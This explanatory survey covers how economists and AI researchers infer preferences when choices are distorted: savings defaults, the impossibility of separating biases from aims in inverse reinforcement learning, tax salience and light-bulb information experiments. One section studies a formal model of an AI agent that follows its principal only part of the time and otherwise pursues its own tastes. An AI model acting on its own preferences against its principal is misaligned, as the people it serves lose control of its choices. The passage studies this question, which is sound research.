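Changing the default to 6 per cent would settle the disagreement, but more records from the same plan would not. Workers who prefer 7, 8 or 9 per cent would then lose at most $180 by staying at the default. If switching costs $180, nobody would contribute more than 6 per cent. If inattention is the explanation, 30 workers would still contribute 7, 8 or 9 per cent.

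### Requiring a choice

An employer can also remove the default. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) studied a large American financial company that had more or less done this unintentionally. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join the company's 401(k) plan. About 5 per cent failed to return it, and the company left them out of the plan, though it did not advertise that it would. It then replaced the form with a telephone line, and anyone who didn't call stayed out of the plan.

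Three months after starting work, 69 per cent of the employees who had to return the form were in the plan, compared with 41 per cent of those hired a year later. The later group took 30 months to reach 69 per cent. The employees who had to return the form also immediately chose about the same savings rates, on average, as similar employees in the later group had after 30 months. Many employees who were outside the plan at three months therefore seem to have been putting off a choice they would eventually make, which is hard to explain if they preferred not to save.

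The company did not assign employees to the two systems at random, but the groups were fairly similar. The largest difference was that 56 per cent of the earlier group were married, compared with 50 per cent of the later group. Under the old system, employees who declined expected to wait until January for another chance, so some may have joined early to avoid the wait. That would explain a gap only in the first year, but the gap was still 17 percentage points after two years. The company made other changes at the same time, such as allowing employees to borrow from their accounts, but most of these made the plan more attractive to the later group. Carroll and colleagues could not separate the effect of requiring a choice from the effect of switching from paper to telephone.

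A deadline might also lead people to choose carelessly. After adjusting for pay, age, sex and marital status, the researchers found less unexplained variation in savings rates among employees who faced the deadline. They interpret this as evidence against haphazard choices, but acknowledge that it could also mean employees gave less thought to their own circumstances.

A compulsory form overcomes both procrastination and inattention, so the comparison cannot separate them. Carroll and colleagues looked for evidence of inattention in a survey that another company had mailed to 1,503 employees who were not in its plan. One question was when they intended to join. Of the 123 who replied, four (3.3 per cent) joined within four months, compared with 3.7 per cent of those who did not. Being made to think about the plan seems to have had little effect, although four is a small number and people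 who answer surveys may differ from those who don't.

Workers may follow advice on some decisions but not others. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, longer-serving employees had not adopted the new default contribution rate, but they did move money towards the default investment fund. Carroll and colleagues infer that people know more about how much they should save than about how to invest their savings. Requiring workers to choose a savings rate may therefore reveal their preferences better than requiring them to choose a fund.

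The same researchers also built a model of procrastination in which the cost of switching varies over time and workers wait until it is low. The loss from staying is proportional to the square of the gap between the default and the preferred rate. Both this model and one without present bias predict that workers with more to gain will switch sooner, and at the financial company those who chose higher savings rates did join sooner.

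With present bias, a worse default can leave a worker better off. If the wrong rate in the earlier example cost $25 a week, postponing the form would seem to the worker to cost 0.7 × (25 + 50) = $52.50, more than the $50 it costs today. The worker would fill it in at once and avoid a year of losses. Carroll and colleagues find that the best policy can be a default in the middle of workers' preferred rates, a default towards one end, or no default, so that workers must choose. Requiring a choice is best when workers procrastinate a lot and want very different rates.

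These results treat workers' preferences without present bias as their true preferences. Carroll and colleagues justify this by assuming that the policy starts one period after the planner sets it, so every worker judges it before it takes effect. Anyone who trusts the later choice more than the earlier one could reject that standard.

### Random defaults in Afghanistan

*Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) tested several explanations with 949 employees of Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator. An open lottery assigned each employee a default contribution to a new savings account of either zero or 5 per cent of salary, which the employee could change, and an employer match of zero, 25 or 50 per cent. After two months, employees with the 5 per cent default were 40 percentage points more likely to be saving than those with the zero default. The 5 per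 cent default raised participation by about as much as the 50 per cent match did.

The lottery gave employees little reason to read the default as advice. Only 6 of 472 employees actively chose to save 5 per cent, and most of those who opted in chose the maximum of 10 per cent. Employees only had to speak to, call or message the personnel department to change their rate, so paperwork cannot explain much of the effect either. Text message reminders did not lead to significant switching, and only 22 of 943 employees changed their rate on the first payday, when they could see the effect on their pay.

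Of the interventions, only a financial consultation led employees to switch. The most effective part seemed to be helping them calculate how much they would save at different rates. Employees who showed more present bias in separate tests were also more likely to keep their default. Blumenstock and colleagues conclude that employees found it difficult to work out the right rate and kept putting it off. The evidence for difficulty is stronger than for procrastination because the researchers could randomly assign consultations but not present bias.

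The consultation could serve as a decision quality instrument if it left employees' preferences unchanged. But the default itself may have changed what they wanted. After six months, the company ended the bonuses and asked everyone to decide whether to continue. Of these employees, 45 per cent chose to save, and participation was 25 per cent higher among those who had started with the 5 per cent default. Two years later, that group still had larger balances.

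Employees may have learned from experience that saving suited them, in which case the later choice is a better guide to their preferences. Or they may have formed a habit they would not have chosen. Either way, an analyst cannot assume that the original default had no effect on choices made after it was removed. The account was a six-month savings product, and workers may think differently about a pension.

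### How much does switching cost?

Other researchers infer the cost of switching from how many workers keep a default that seems worse for them. *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov, 2015) considers models in which people keep the default because of switching costs, procrastination, inattention or anchoring. Its estimates imply an average switching cost of around $2,000, according to a 2019 draft of Taha Choukhmane's *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*. In these estimates, about 40 per cent of workers have no switching cost, and the average among the rest is above $3,000.

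Filling in a form seems unlikely to be this unpleasant. The published version of Choukhmane (2025) estimates a cost of about $250, using data from more than 100 American retirement plans and a panel of British workers. This estimate is lower largely because workers who save little at first can save more later.

A worker earns $40,000, and their employer adds 50 cents to every dollar they contribute, on up to 6 per cent of salary. The worker would like to save 4 per cent a year for three years. If they contribute nothing in the first year, they miss $800 of the employer's money that year, but they can recover it by saving 6 per cent in each of the next two years. Their own contributions then total 12 per cent of a year's salary and the employer's total 6 per cent, the same as if they had saved 4 per cent every year. They lose only the investment returns on the delayed contributions, so a small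 switching cost, such as the effort of filling in a form, can explain the delay.

Workers do appear to catch up. In the 2019 draft, Choukhmane found that after three years the median worker who had to opt in had contributed about as much in total as the median worker enrolled automatically. The published study finds that automatic enrolment had modestly raised average savings by then and made savings less unequal. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) also estimates a modest long-run increase in saving, of 0.6 per cent of income, after allowing for workers who leave their jobs and withdraw their money.

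Choukhmane also compared switching costs with anchoring. If workers anchor on the default, a higher default should raise their contributions. But if they face switching costs, a higher default should drive some of them out of the plan. A worker who would rather save nothing might stay at a 3 per cent default but leave a 6 per cent one, and would then go all the way to zero.

The *Online Appendix for Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* reports results for 101 American plans that raised a default savings rate already above zero, with 245 other plans for comparison. Raising the default by 2 percentage points lowered participation by about 1 point, and raising it by 4 lowered participation by about 3. More workers also chose positive rates below the old default. In Choukhmane's models, a higher default would raise participation under either anchoring or loss aversion.

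The result also counts against the simplest form of inattention, in which a fixed share of workers never look at their rate, whatever the default. Further evidence against it comes from an unusually high default of 12 per cent, where Laibson, Madrian and Choi report that only about 25 per cent of workers remained after 12 months, compared with about half under lower defaults. How far the default is from a worker's preferred rate evidently matters. But most of the effects on participation are small, and they are consistent with some workers anchoring or paying no attention while others respond to costs.

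The $250 estimate also doesn't establish what the cost consists of. Choukhmane's switching cost can include filling in a form, seeking advice, paying attention or working out the best rate. Workers could make the same choices whether they really give up time and effort to switch or merely behave as though switching were costly, perhaps because they procrastinate. A planner should count the cost as a loss when workers switch in the first case, but count little or none of it in the second.

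Choukhmane's results for people who change jobs seem to conflict with the experiment in Afghanistan. British workers whose previous employer had enrolled them automatically were about 13 percentage points less likely to join a plan at a new employer where they had to opt in. Choukhmane suggests that they needed to save less because they had already saved more. They may also have expected the new employer to enrol them soon, since the government was extending automatic enrolment to smaller companies. Among workers whose new employer was not due to start automatic enrolment within a year, the estimated fall was 7.5 points and not statistically significant. The Afghan employees were deciding whether to keep saving in a familiar account, while the British workers had to join a new plan. Automatic enrolment could therefore have formed a habit of saving in the existing account that did not extend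 to joining a new plan.

### Choosing a default when the explanation is uncertain

An employer may have to set a default before anyone knows why workers follow it. Bernheim and colleagues show that the best default rate, and how much the choice of rate matters, depend on the model of behaviour, the details of the plan, and which choices the analyst accepts as evidence of welfare. For example, if a worker procrastinates, the analyst would infer a greater burden of switching from choices made when the form is due than from choices made in advance.

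Two recommendations are reasonably robust across these models. One is to set the default at the highest rate that the employer matches. A generous match makes many workers want exactly that rate, and this default lets them have it without switching. The other is to set the default at zero. Under the model of Carroll and colleagues, this could help because zero is so far from what some workers want that they switch quickly, while those who want to save little can stay at the default.

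People who agree on a model of behaviour can still disagree about policy. In Choukhmane's 2019 analysis, requiring workers to opt in is better than automatic enrolment if the planner discounts the future as workers do and gives no special weight to those on low incomes. If the planner is more patient than workers or more concerned about inequality, the analysis favours a default near the highest contribution rate that the employer matches.

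### When the analyst knows how frames distort choices

In *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, Jean-Michel Benkert and Nick Netzer (2018) ask what an analyst could learn if the model of behaviour were known. They adapt Rubinstein and Salant's distortion function so that a true ranking and a frame together determine exactly one displayed ranking. The analyst knows this function and observes the person's choices. One frame counts as better than another if, for every true ranking that fits the data, it leads to choices at least as good from every menu and sometimes better.

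It may be impossible to establish which savings rate a worker prefers, even with complete data on their choices. Suppose a worker reads down a list of rates and takes the first that is good enough, and the analyst knows that the worker's two favourite rates are always good enough. The worker takes 3 per cent when the list runs 3, 6, 10 and takes 6 per cent when it runs 6, 3, 10. They never take 10 per cent when another rate is available, so 10 is the worst of the three. But a worker who prefers 3 to 6 would make the same choices under every order of the list as one who prefers 6 to 3, so the employer cannot tell which of the two rates to put first.

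Benkert and Netzer generalise this argument. If the ranking that a satisficing worker displays in any one frame were the true one, the worker's two favourite rates would be the same two as before, so their choices in all the other frames would be unchanged. The displayed ranking therefore fits all the data. If it is true, the frame in which the worker displayed it caused no mistakes, so no other frame can be shown to be better. The same reasoning applies to every frame, so observing more orders would not help.

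An analyst can learn much more about a worker who takes the default whenever it is available and otherwise takes the best rate on offer. Suppose the plan has rates of 3, 6 and 10 per cent. The worker chooses 6 over 10 when the employer withdraws a default of 3 per cent, and 6 over 3 when it withdraws a default of 10 per cent. The worker's favourite is therefore 6 per cent. Making it the default prevents every mistake, because the worker takes it when it is available and chooses the better of the other two when it is not.

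In a model like this, each possible true ranking has some frame that would prevent every mistake, so an analyst who identifies the best frame also identifies the preference. The worker makes no mistakes in the best frame, so the ranking they display in it is their true ranking.

Even when every frame leads to some mistakes, it is sometimes possible to identify the best frame without knowing a person's full preference. Suppose a worker can't distinguish between two cheap investment funds, A and B, and always picks A because it comes first in the alphabet. Without advertising, the worker correctly judges an expensive fund, C, to be worse than either, but an advertisement makes them choose C over both. An observer can't tell from these choices whether A or B suits the worker better. But removing the advertisement improves every choice that includes C and doesn't change the choice between A and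 B, so the employer should remove it whichever cheap fund the worker would prefer.

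## When aims and errors are both unknown

Benkert and Netzer's analyst knows exactly how each frame distorts choices. Researchers who want machines to learn people's aims by watching them usually don't know this. Their method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, typically assumes that people pursue their aims perfectly or with random errors. But many human errors are systematic, so a machine would have to learn the errors along with the aims. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the two cannot be told apart from behaviour alone.

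### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person's behaviour with a *policy*, π, which gives the action the person takes in every state of the world. A *reward function*, R, gives the value to that person of each action in each state. A *planner*, p, is the rule that turns the reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A planner and a reward function fit the behaviour if p(R) = π. A planner resembles Rubinstein and Salant's distortion function, except that it can map reward functions to policies in any way.

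The observer in this set-up already knows the whole policy, so watching for longer would add nothing. Suppose the policy is always to pick tea over coffee. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Picks tea, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |

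A person who picks tea over coffee under every default may want tea. They may instead prefer coffee but always pick the worse option, like the person in Rubinstein and Salant's example whose choices are consistent but reverse their true ranking. Or they may have no aims and follow a fixed rule. All three explanations fit the choices, so varying the frame does not help tell them apart.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy, because for any policy there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward function is.

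Leaving out ties, the person can rank tea above coffee or coffee above tea. A planner assigns a choice to each ranking, so there are four planners: pick the higher-ranked drink, pick the lower-ranked one, always pick tea, and always pick coffee. The two rankings and four planners form eight pairs, four of which lead to tea. Tea ranks higher in two of those four and coffee in the other two. An observer who began by treating all eight pairs as equally likely would therefore still think either ranking equally likely after seeing the person choose tea. The same is true with more options or more frames, because every ranking has the same number of planners that lead to the observed policy.

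This ignorance can lead a helper to choose badly. If one drink is worth 1 to the person and the other −1, ordering the wrong one loses 2. A helper who doesn't know which drink the person prefers can toss a coin and lose 1 on average, and no other way of choosing has a smaller average loss in the worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever a helper does, some reward function makes the loss at least half the largest possible loss.

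### Choosing the simplest explanation

When several theories fit the same evidence, scientists often choose the simplest, and Manzini and Mariotti recommend something similar for models of choice. Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that this rule does not select the right planner and reward function. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of an object.

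A program that produces a planner and a reward function can produce the policy too, by applying one to the other. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than any pair that fits it. Conversely, a program that produces the policy needs only a few extra symbols to produce the pair in the last row of the table, a planner that follows the policy and a reward of zero for everything. For any pair (p, R) that fits,

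K(rule-follower with no aims) ≤ K(π) + a ≤ K(p, R) + a + b,

where a and b are the small costs of these two steps. The rule-follower is thus close to the simplest explanation there can be. The same goes for a maximiser whose only aim is to do whatever the policy prescribes, and for a minimiser with the opposite aim.

Even if an observer rules out these three pairs as too artificial, any other pair also has a double with the opposite aims. The double reverses the sign of every reward, and its planner reverses the signs back before using them. The behaviour stays the same, and the program grows by only a few symbols. Further observations cannot widen this small difference in length, and which program is shorter may depend on the programming language.

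The argument holds only in languages where steps such as reversing a sign take little code. In a contrived language, the program for the right pair could be the single symbol 0. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

They also have to argue that the pair people would accept as right is much more complex than the artificial ones, which they only conjecture. The right pair would have to specify how strongly an anchor affects what a person will pay for wine, for chocolates and for everything else. It would also have to settle what counts as an error, and people disagree about that. In Slovic and Tversky's study of choices between gambles, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

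This part of the case is weaker. If people's brains contain something like aims and a planner, the right pair may be very complex and still be the simplest way to produce the behaviour. A similar argument would seem to count against physics, since a "law" that merely lists every event fits the evidence as well as a real one. Physicists can test rival laws with a new experiment, but every pair that fits the policy predicts the same behaviour in every state. The double with the opposite aims is still about as simple as the right pair, however complex that pair is, so the objection does not affect it.

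### Realistic limits on planners

People have limited time and memory, so an observer could exclude planners that no brain could run. Armstrong and Mindermann consider several versions of this idea. One counts a program's running time as well as its length, but the rule-follower with no aims takes hardly any longer to run than the policy itself. Another requires the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That excludes the three artificial pairs, but an observer could still divide the possible states into two groups and use a different artificial pair for each.

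A more ambitious proposal, *resource rationality*, treats many biases as the best use of limited mental resources. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that it seems extremely difficult to apply in practice and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, an assumption they reject.

If experiments show that a person can compare only three options at once, an observer can rule out any model of their decision-making that compares ten at once. But finding the worst of three options takes as many comparisons as finding the best. Limits on time or memory therefore cannot distinguish someone who picks the best option by their own aims from someone with the opposite aims who picks the worst, so the observer also needs an assumption about what the person's thinking is for.

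Evidence about a person's thinking presents the same difficulty. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her hand almost certainly wins, but Bob is betting as if his were better, and Alice stays in. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. Someone who could observe her reasoning process might see which evidence she used, but only if they already knew which parts of it represented the cards and which represented Bob. Watching her play when she knows Bob's hand would also help, provided she doesn't systematically do the opposite of what she wants.

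Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for beliefs about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that people must share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about each other's aims and mistakes. Economists rely on them too. Goldin and Reck's consistency principle, for example, implies that someone who picks tea under every default prefers tea, which rules out every row of the table except the first. The theorem shows that no record of choices could have established this assumption, but it does not show that the assumption is wrong.

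### An agent with tastes of its own

Two sets of aims can also influence the same choices when one party chooses for another. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, models an AI agent that chooses on behalf of a person, its principal. The agent sometimes follows the principal's tastes and sometimes its own, and picks option x from menu S with probability

ρ(x, S) = α · u(x)/u(S) + (1 − α) · v(x)/v(S).

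Here u(x) is the value of x to the principal and v(x) its value to the agent, while u(S) and v(S) are the sums of these values over the menu S. The *compliance* parameter, α, is the probability that the agent follows the principal. Each half of the formula is a *Luce rule*, under which an option worth twice as much as another is chosen twice as often, whatever else is on the menu.

Suppose tea, coffee and juice are worth 3, 2 and 1 to the principal but 1, 2 and 3 to the agent, and α is one half.

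| Menu | Following the principal | Following itself | What the agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, coffee, juice | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Tea, coffee | 3/5, 2/5 | 1/3, 2/3 | 7/15, 8/15 |

The agent picks tea and coffee equally often from the full menu, but picks coffee more often than tea when juice is not available. No single Luce rule could produce this change. With juice on the menu, the agent picks it half the time when following its own tastes but only one time in six when following the principal's. Most of its choices of tea or coffee therefore come from following the principal, who prefers tea. Without juice, half come from each set of tastes. Suleymanov proves that the ratio of choice frequencies for some pair of options must change between menus whenever the two sets of tastes differ and α is strictly between 0 and 1.

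If the observer has also recorded the principal's own choices, these changes reveal α. Subtracting the principal's part from the agent's choices leaves a remainder that must follow a Luce rule, so the ratio of tea to coffee in it must be the same on both menus:

(1/3 − α/2) / (1/3 − α/3) = (7/15 − 3α/5) / (8/15 − 2α/5).

When we multiply out, the squared terms cancel and leave 1/45 = α × 2/45, so α = 1/2. The remainder gives the agent's own tastes.

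Without the principal's choices, the observer cannot tell whose tastes are whose. Suppose one set of tastes leads to tea over coffee one time in three and governs three-quarters of the choices. The other leads to tea five times in nine and governs the remaining quarter. The agent then picks tea with probability

3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 5/9 = 7/18.

The sum is the same whichever part belongs to the principal. In general, (u, v, α) and (v, u, 1 − α) produce identical choices from every menu. For example, an agent that defers to its principal three-quarters of the time makes the same choices as one that defers a quarter of the time, if the agent and principal swap tastes.

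Suleymanov proves that with at least four options and changing ratios, an observer can nearly always recover both sets of tastes and their weights, but not which set is the agent's and which is the principal's. This is enough to measure how far the two disagree. If the observer also assumed that the agent follows its principal more than half the time, they could tell which set is whose.

Even when the principal's choices are known, the agent's tastes remain unidentified if the two sets of choices match exactly. The agent may share the principal's tastes, or may have different ones and always defer. The difference could matter later, because a small fall in compliance would do little harm if the tastes are shared but could do a lot if they differ.

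The model avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assuming that both parties more often choose what they value more. An agent that meant to serve its principal but mistakenly reversed every value would appear in the model as an agent with opposite tastes.

### Learning the bias as well

One approach to an unknown bias is to let a machine learn the planner from demonstrations. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) reports that this could lead to better estimates of people's rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the learned planner was only approximate, and the loss from using it instead of an exact one was much larger than this benefit.

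Later work therefore restricts the kind of bias. Even when the bias is known, a person's choices may not reveal their aims. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example. Joining a gym costs 1, exercising one period later costs 16, and the benefit a period after that is 30. The person divides a payoff one period away by 2 and a payoff two periods away by 3. Joining and then exercising looks worthwhile at first, because its value is −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. Someone who foresees this never joins, and neither does someone who would get no benefit from exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that with this kind of discounting, behaviour generally reveals too little about the rewards to identify the best course of action.

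If the strength of the bias is also unknown, the observer can infer even less. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) prove that for any values of β and δ, the two factors in the model of present bias, some utility function reproduces the observed choices exactly. Their remedy is an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that some circumstance affects a person's future but not what they get from acting today. For example, two employees may face the same work today but have different chances of promotion next year. If they choose differently, the reason must be the weight they give to the future.

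With two such restrictions, only a finite number of combinations of β and δ fit the choices, and each implies one utility function. The result holds only if people foresee their own present bias. Separate estimates of β and δ also tend to be imprecise. A person with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 and a person with β = 1 and δ = 0.7 both give next period's payoff a weight of 0.7. They differ only in later periods, with the first giving the period after next a weight of 0.7 and the second a weight of 0.49. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking instead for evidence closer to a preference reversal, such as people's willingness to restrict their own future options.

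People may also choose badly because they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of learner. It assumes only that the first learner's average loss from not picking the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer can learn which option is best for this learner, but not how much better it is than the others. The second learner picks each option with a probability proportional to e<sup>βr</sup>, where r is the learner's current estimate of the option's reward and β now measures how reliably the learner picks the better option. An observer can also learn from this learner's mistakes how much worse an option is, because the learner picks a slightly worse option more often than a terrible one. If the learner settles into picking one film over another 73 per cent of the time and β is 1,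 the difference in reward is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

If β were 2, the same choices would imply a difference of only a half, and a negative β would reverse the ranking. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that β is not negative, which excludes the minimiser. Response times offer some evidence about strength of preference, since people tend to decide faster when one option is much better. In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) find that including these times changes estimates of how people weigh the present against the future. But speed does not show which option is better, because a minimiser would also decide quickly when the options are far apart.

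Mistaken beliefs are harder to separate from aims. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) considers people who decide how much to find out before choosing. The study finds no way to identify their utility in general if their initial beliefs could be anything, but utility can be identified if those beliefs are only moderately wrong.

Some people misread the results of their own choices. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly picks an option, sees whether it turns out well and updates their beliefs. For example, a diner might remember every good meal correctly but half of the bad ones as good. If 40 per cent of a restaurant's meals are good, this diner will come to believe that 70 per cent are. The diner's visits will follow the same pattern as those of an unbiased diner in a town where the restaurants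 are as good as the first diner believes. Someone who sees only the visits cannot tell the two diners apart, however long they watch. In simulations of such biases, even the best possible classifier did no better than chance.

Intervening can reveal a different bias, in which people who are confident in an option tend to see its failures as successes. Biechy and colleagues have the observer make a favourite option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives it up, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In their simulations, 16 forced failures in a row distinguished the two types fairly reliably. The test cannot detect a fixed bias in someone who always recognises a failure but overlooks some successes, because the forced failures look the same to them as to an unbiased user. It is also not ready for use on real people, since Biechy and colleagues consider 16 consecutive failures far too disruptive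 and would strictly prohibit fabricated outcomes.

Directing people's attention is a gentler way to vary the error. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) applies this to people who teach robots by demonstration. Someone showing a robot how to carry a cup might think about speed and forget about the vase beside the path. The robot can then ask them to demonstrate again while paying attention to the vase. The method assumes that the person has the same aims in both demonstrations but allows each feature to influence their behaviour differently. Like Goldin and Reck's decision quality instrument, it works only if the request does not change what the person wants.

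## Hidden sales taxes and light bulbs

Economists have also shown people costs they may have overlooked, such as the tax on a deodorant or the running costs of a light bulb. Their method relies on a *trusted frame*, a setting in which the analyst assumes that people choose what they prefer. If a shopper buys a product when the tax is easy to miss but leaves it when the shelf shows the full price, the analyst treats the second choice as the shopper's preference and the first as a mistake. In Bernheim and Rangel's terms, the analyst drops the first choice from the welfare-relevant domain.

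The two choices also show how large the mistake can be. Suppose a product costs $10 on the shelf and tax adds 74 cents at the till. A shopper who would buy it at a full price of $10 but not $10.74 must value it between those prices. If they forget the tax and buy it, they lose at most 74 cents.

### New price tags in a supermarket

Most American shops leave sales tax off the price on the shelf. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, tested whether shoppers still take it into account. They worked with a supermarket in Northern California, where the tax was 7.375 per cent. For three weeks in early 2006, about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants had a second tag below the usual one, showing the price with and without tax.

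The researchers first tested the tags on a class of undergraduates, who looked at a photograph of the shelves, picked two products and wrote down the total they would pay at the till. With the ordinary tags, 18 per cent came within 25 cents of the right amount, compared with 75 per cent with the new tags.

In the supermarket, each category of tagged products sold 1.30 fewer units a week than before, while other toiletries in the same store sold 0.84 more, a difference of 2.14. In two similar stores without the new tags, the same categories gained 0.06 units relative to other toiletries. Chetty and colleagues therefore estimated that the tags reduced sales by 2.20 units a week, or 7.6 per cent. They repeated the calculation for randomly chosen groups of products in other periods and stores, and about 7 per cent of the results showed a fall at least as large.

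To turn this into a measure of attention, they compared it with the effect of a price rise. Shoppers who already counted the whole tax would learn nothing from the new tags and buy as much as before. Shoppers who ignored the tax would react as if the price had gone up by 7.375 per cent. For these products, a price rise of 1 per cent reduced sales by 1.59 per cent, so if everyone had been ignoring the tax, sales should have fallen by 1.59 × 7.375, or about 11.7 per cent. The actual fall was 65 per cent of that. The remaining 35 per cent is the degree of attention, θ:

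θ = 1 − 7.6 / (1.59 × 7.375) = 0.35.

A 10 per cent tax increase would thus reduce sales by as much as a 3.5 per cent price increase. This figure is an average, so about a third of shoppers may have counted the whole tax, or everyone may have counted about a third of it. The figure also depends heavily on the estimated response to prices. Earlier research on similar products from the same chain found that a 1 per cent price rise reduced sales by between 1 and 1.5 per cent. At the lower end of that range, θ would be about zero.

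Shoppers may also have disliked an aisle with 750 extra tags. Chetty and colleagues therefore looked at beer, on which American states levy two taxes. The shelf price includes the excise tax, while the cashier adds the sales tax. Between 1970 and 2003, when a higher excise tax raised the total price by 1 per cent, beer consumption fell by 0.84 per cent on average across their estimates. When a higher sales tax raised the total price by the same amount, consumption fell by only 0.03 per cent.

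Part of this difference arises because sales tax also raises the prices of many other goods, so people have less reason to switch away from beer. Correcting for this raises the second figure to 0.05. Dividing it by 0.84 gives a θ of 0.06, even lower than in the supermarket. People still responded differently to the two taxes after three years, so they did not seem to be slowly learning about the sales tax.

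### What a light bulb costs to run

The running cost of a light bulb is harder to see than a sales tax, because people pay it over years of electricity bills. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, studied compact fluorescent bulbs, which last longer than incandescent bulbs and use a quarter of the electricity. They gave 1,533 Americans from a nationally representative panel $10 each to spend on either a pack of one fluorescent bulb or a pack of four incandescent bulbs. Each pack normally cost about $4.

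Most participants made 15 choices between the packs at different prices, read two screens of information and then made the same 15 choices again. One choice, picked at random, was carried out. The treatment group learned that eight years of light, including electricity, would cost $56 with incandescent bulbs and $16 with a fluorescent one, and had to type in the difference. The control group read about the number of light bulbs in American buildings and trends in sales.

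Before reading anything, participants were willing to pay an average of $2.90 more for the fluorescent pack than for the other. The information raised this premium by $2.30 compared with the control group. When the packs cost the same, 77 per cent of the treatment group chose the fluorescent bulb, 12 percentage points more than in the control group.

If the information removed people's ignorance and inattention and had no other effect, $2.30 is the average size of their mistake. Allcott and Taubinsky call such information a "pure nudge", and they regard the assumption that the information was one as perhaps the greatest weakness of the approach.

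A subsidy affects only people who are close to switching, so a planner needs to know how large their mistakes are. Among participants who would have switched to the fluorescent bulb for a discount of up to $1, the information raised the bulb's value to them by $2.11 on average. The method that Chetty and colleagues used in the supermarket would have suggested a mistake of only 94 cents, because the information led about as many people to choose the bulb as a 94-cent price cut.

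The two measures can differ. Suppose ten shoppers each value the fluorescent bulb at 50 cents less than the other bulb, and information raises its value by $10 for only two of them. The average mistake is $2, but only those two switch, while a $1 discount would have persuaded all ten to switch. An analyst who looked only at sales would think the information was worth much less than a dollar. The sales-based measure is reliable only when people's mistakes are fairly similar, or in other special cases. Allcott and Taubinsky could avoid it because they observed each person's valuation in both frames.

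With their own measure, they estimate that the best subsidy is about $3 a pack. Banning incandescent bulbs would cost consumers 44 cents a pack on average, because many still strongly preferred them after reading about the savings.

### Does information only inform?

Participants may have chosen the fluorescent bulb to please the researchers. To check, Allcott and Taubinsky also told part of the treatment group that fluorescent bulbs contain mercury and take time to warm up. These participants had less reason to think the researchers wanted them to buy one, yet the information raised their valuations by almost as much ($2.14). When asked what the study was for, participants gave many different answers. Those who scored high on a test of how much they adapt their behaviour to other people did not respond more strongly to the information.

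These checks make it less likely that pressure to please the researchers explains the results, but the information may still have drawn too much attention to cost. Someone who has just typed in a saving of $40 may give it more weight than they would when using the bulb at home.

The information may also have corrected too little. In a later survey, only about 30 per cent of the treatment group gave an accurate figure for the savings, and the effect on their valuations was 34 per cent larger than average. Surprisingly, news of a $40 saving also raised valuations by only $2.30. Some people will have known about it already, and others may have expected to break the bulb long before the eight years were up. But people may also undervalue a saving that comes in small amounts over many years, even when they know the total. Allcott and Taubinsky noticed that unusually many participants valued the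 two packs almost equally, which could reflect this. In an illustrative calculation that treats these people as undervaluing the savings, a ban would benefit consumers by $1.22 a pack.

In a second experiment, researchers gave a short survey and a coupon to 1,087 customers at four branches of a home improvement chain. Half of the customers also saw the running costs of the bulbs they planned to buy. Seeing these costs raised the share buying fluorescent bulbs by 0.4 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero, while an extra 20 per cent discount raised it by about 10 points.

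The sales figures cannot distinguish between two explanations. Customers may already have been well informed by the shops' displays about electricity use, in which case their ordinary choices were not mistakes. Or they may have forgotten the information by the time they had looked through hundreds of packs, in which case it failed to correct their mistakes.

### Pharmacists and headache pills

An analyst can look for people who already know the facts instead of informing people who don't. In 2013 the pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 Bayer aspirin tablets for $6.29 and 100 of its own, with the same active ingredient and dose, for $1.99. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) combined purchase records from American households with surveys of their occupations and knowledge. The average household chose a national brand for 26 per cent of its headache remedies, compared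 with 9 per cent for pharmacists.

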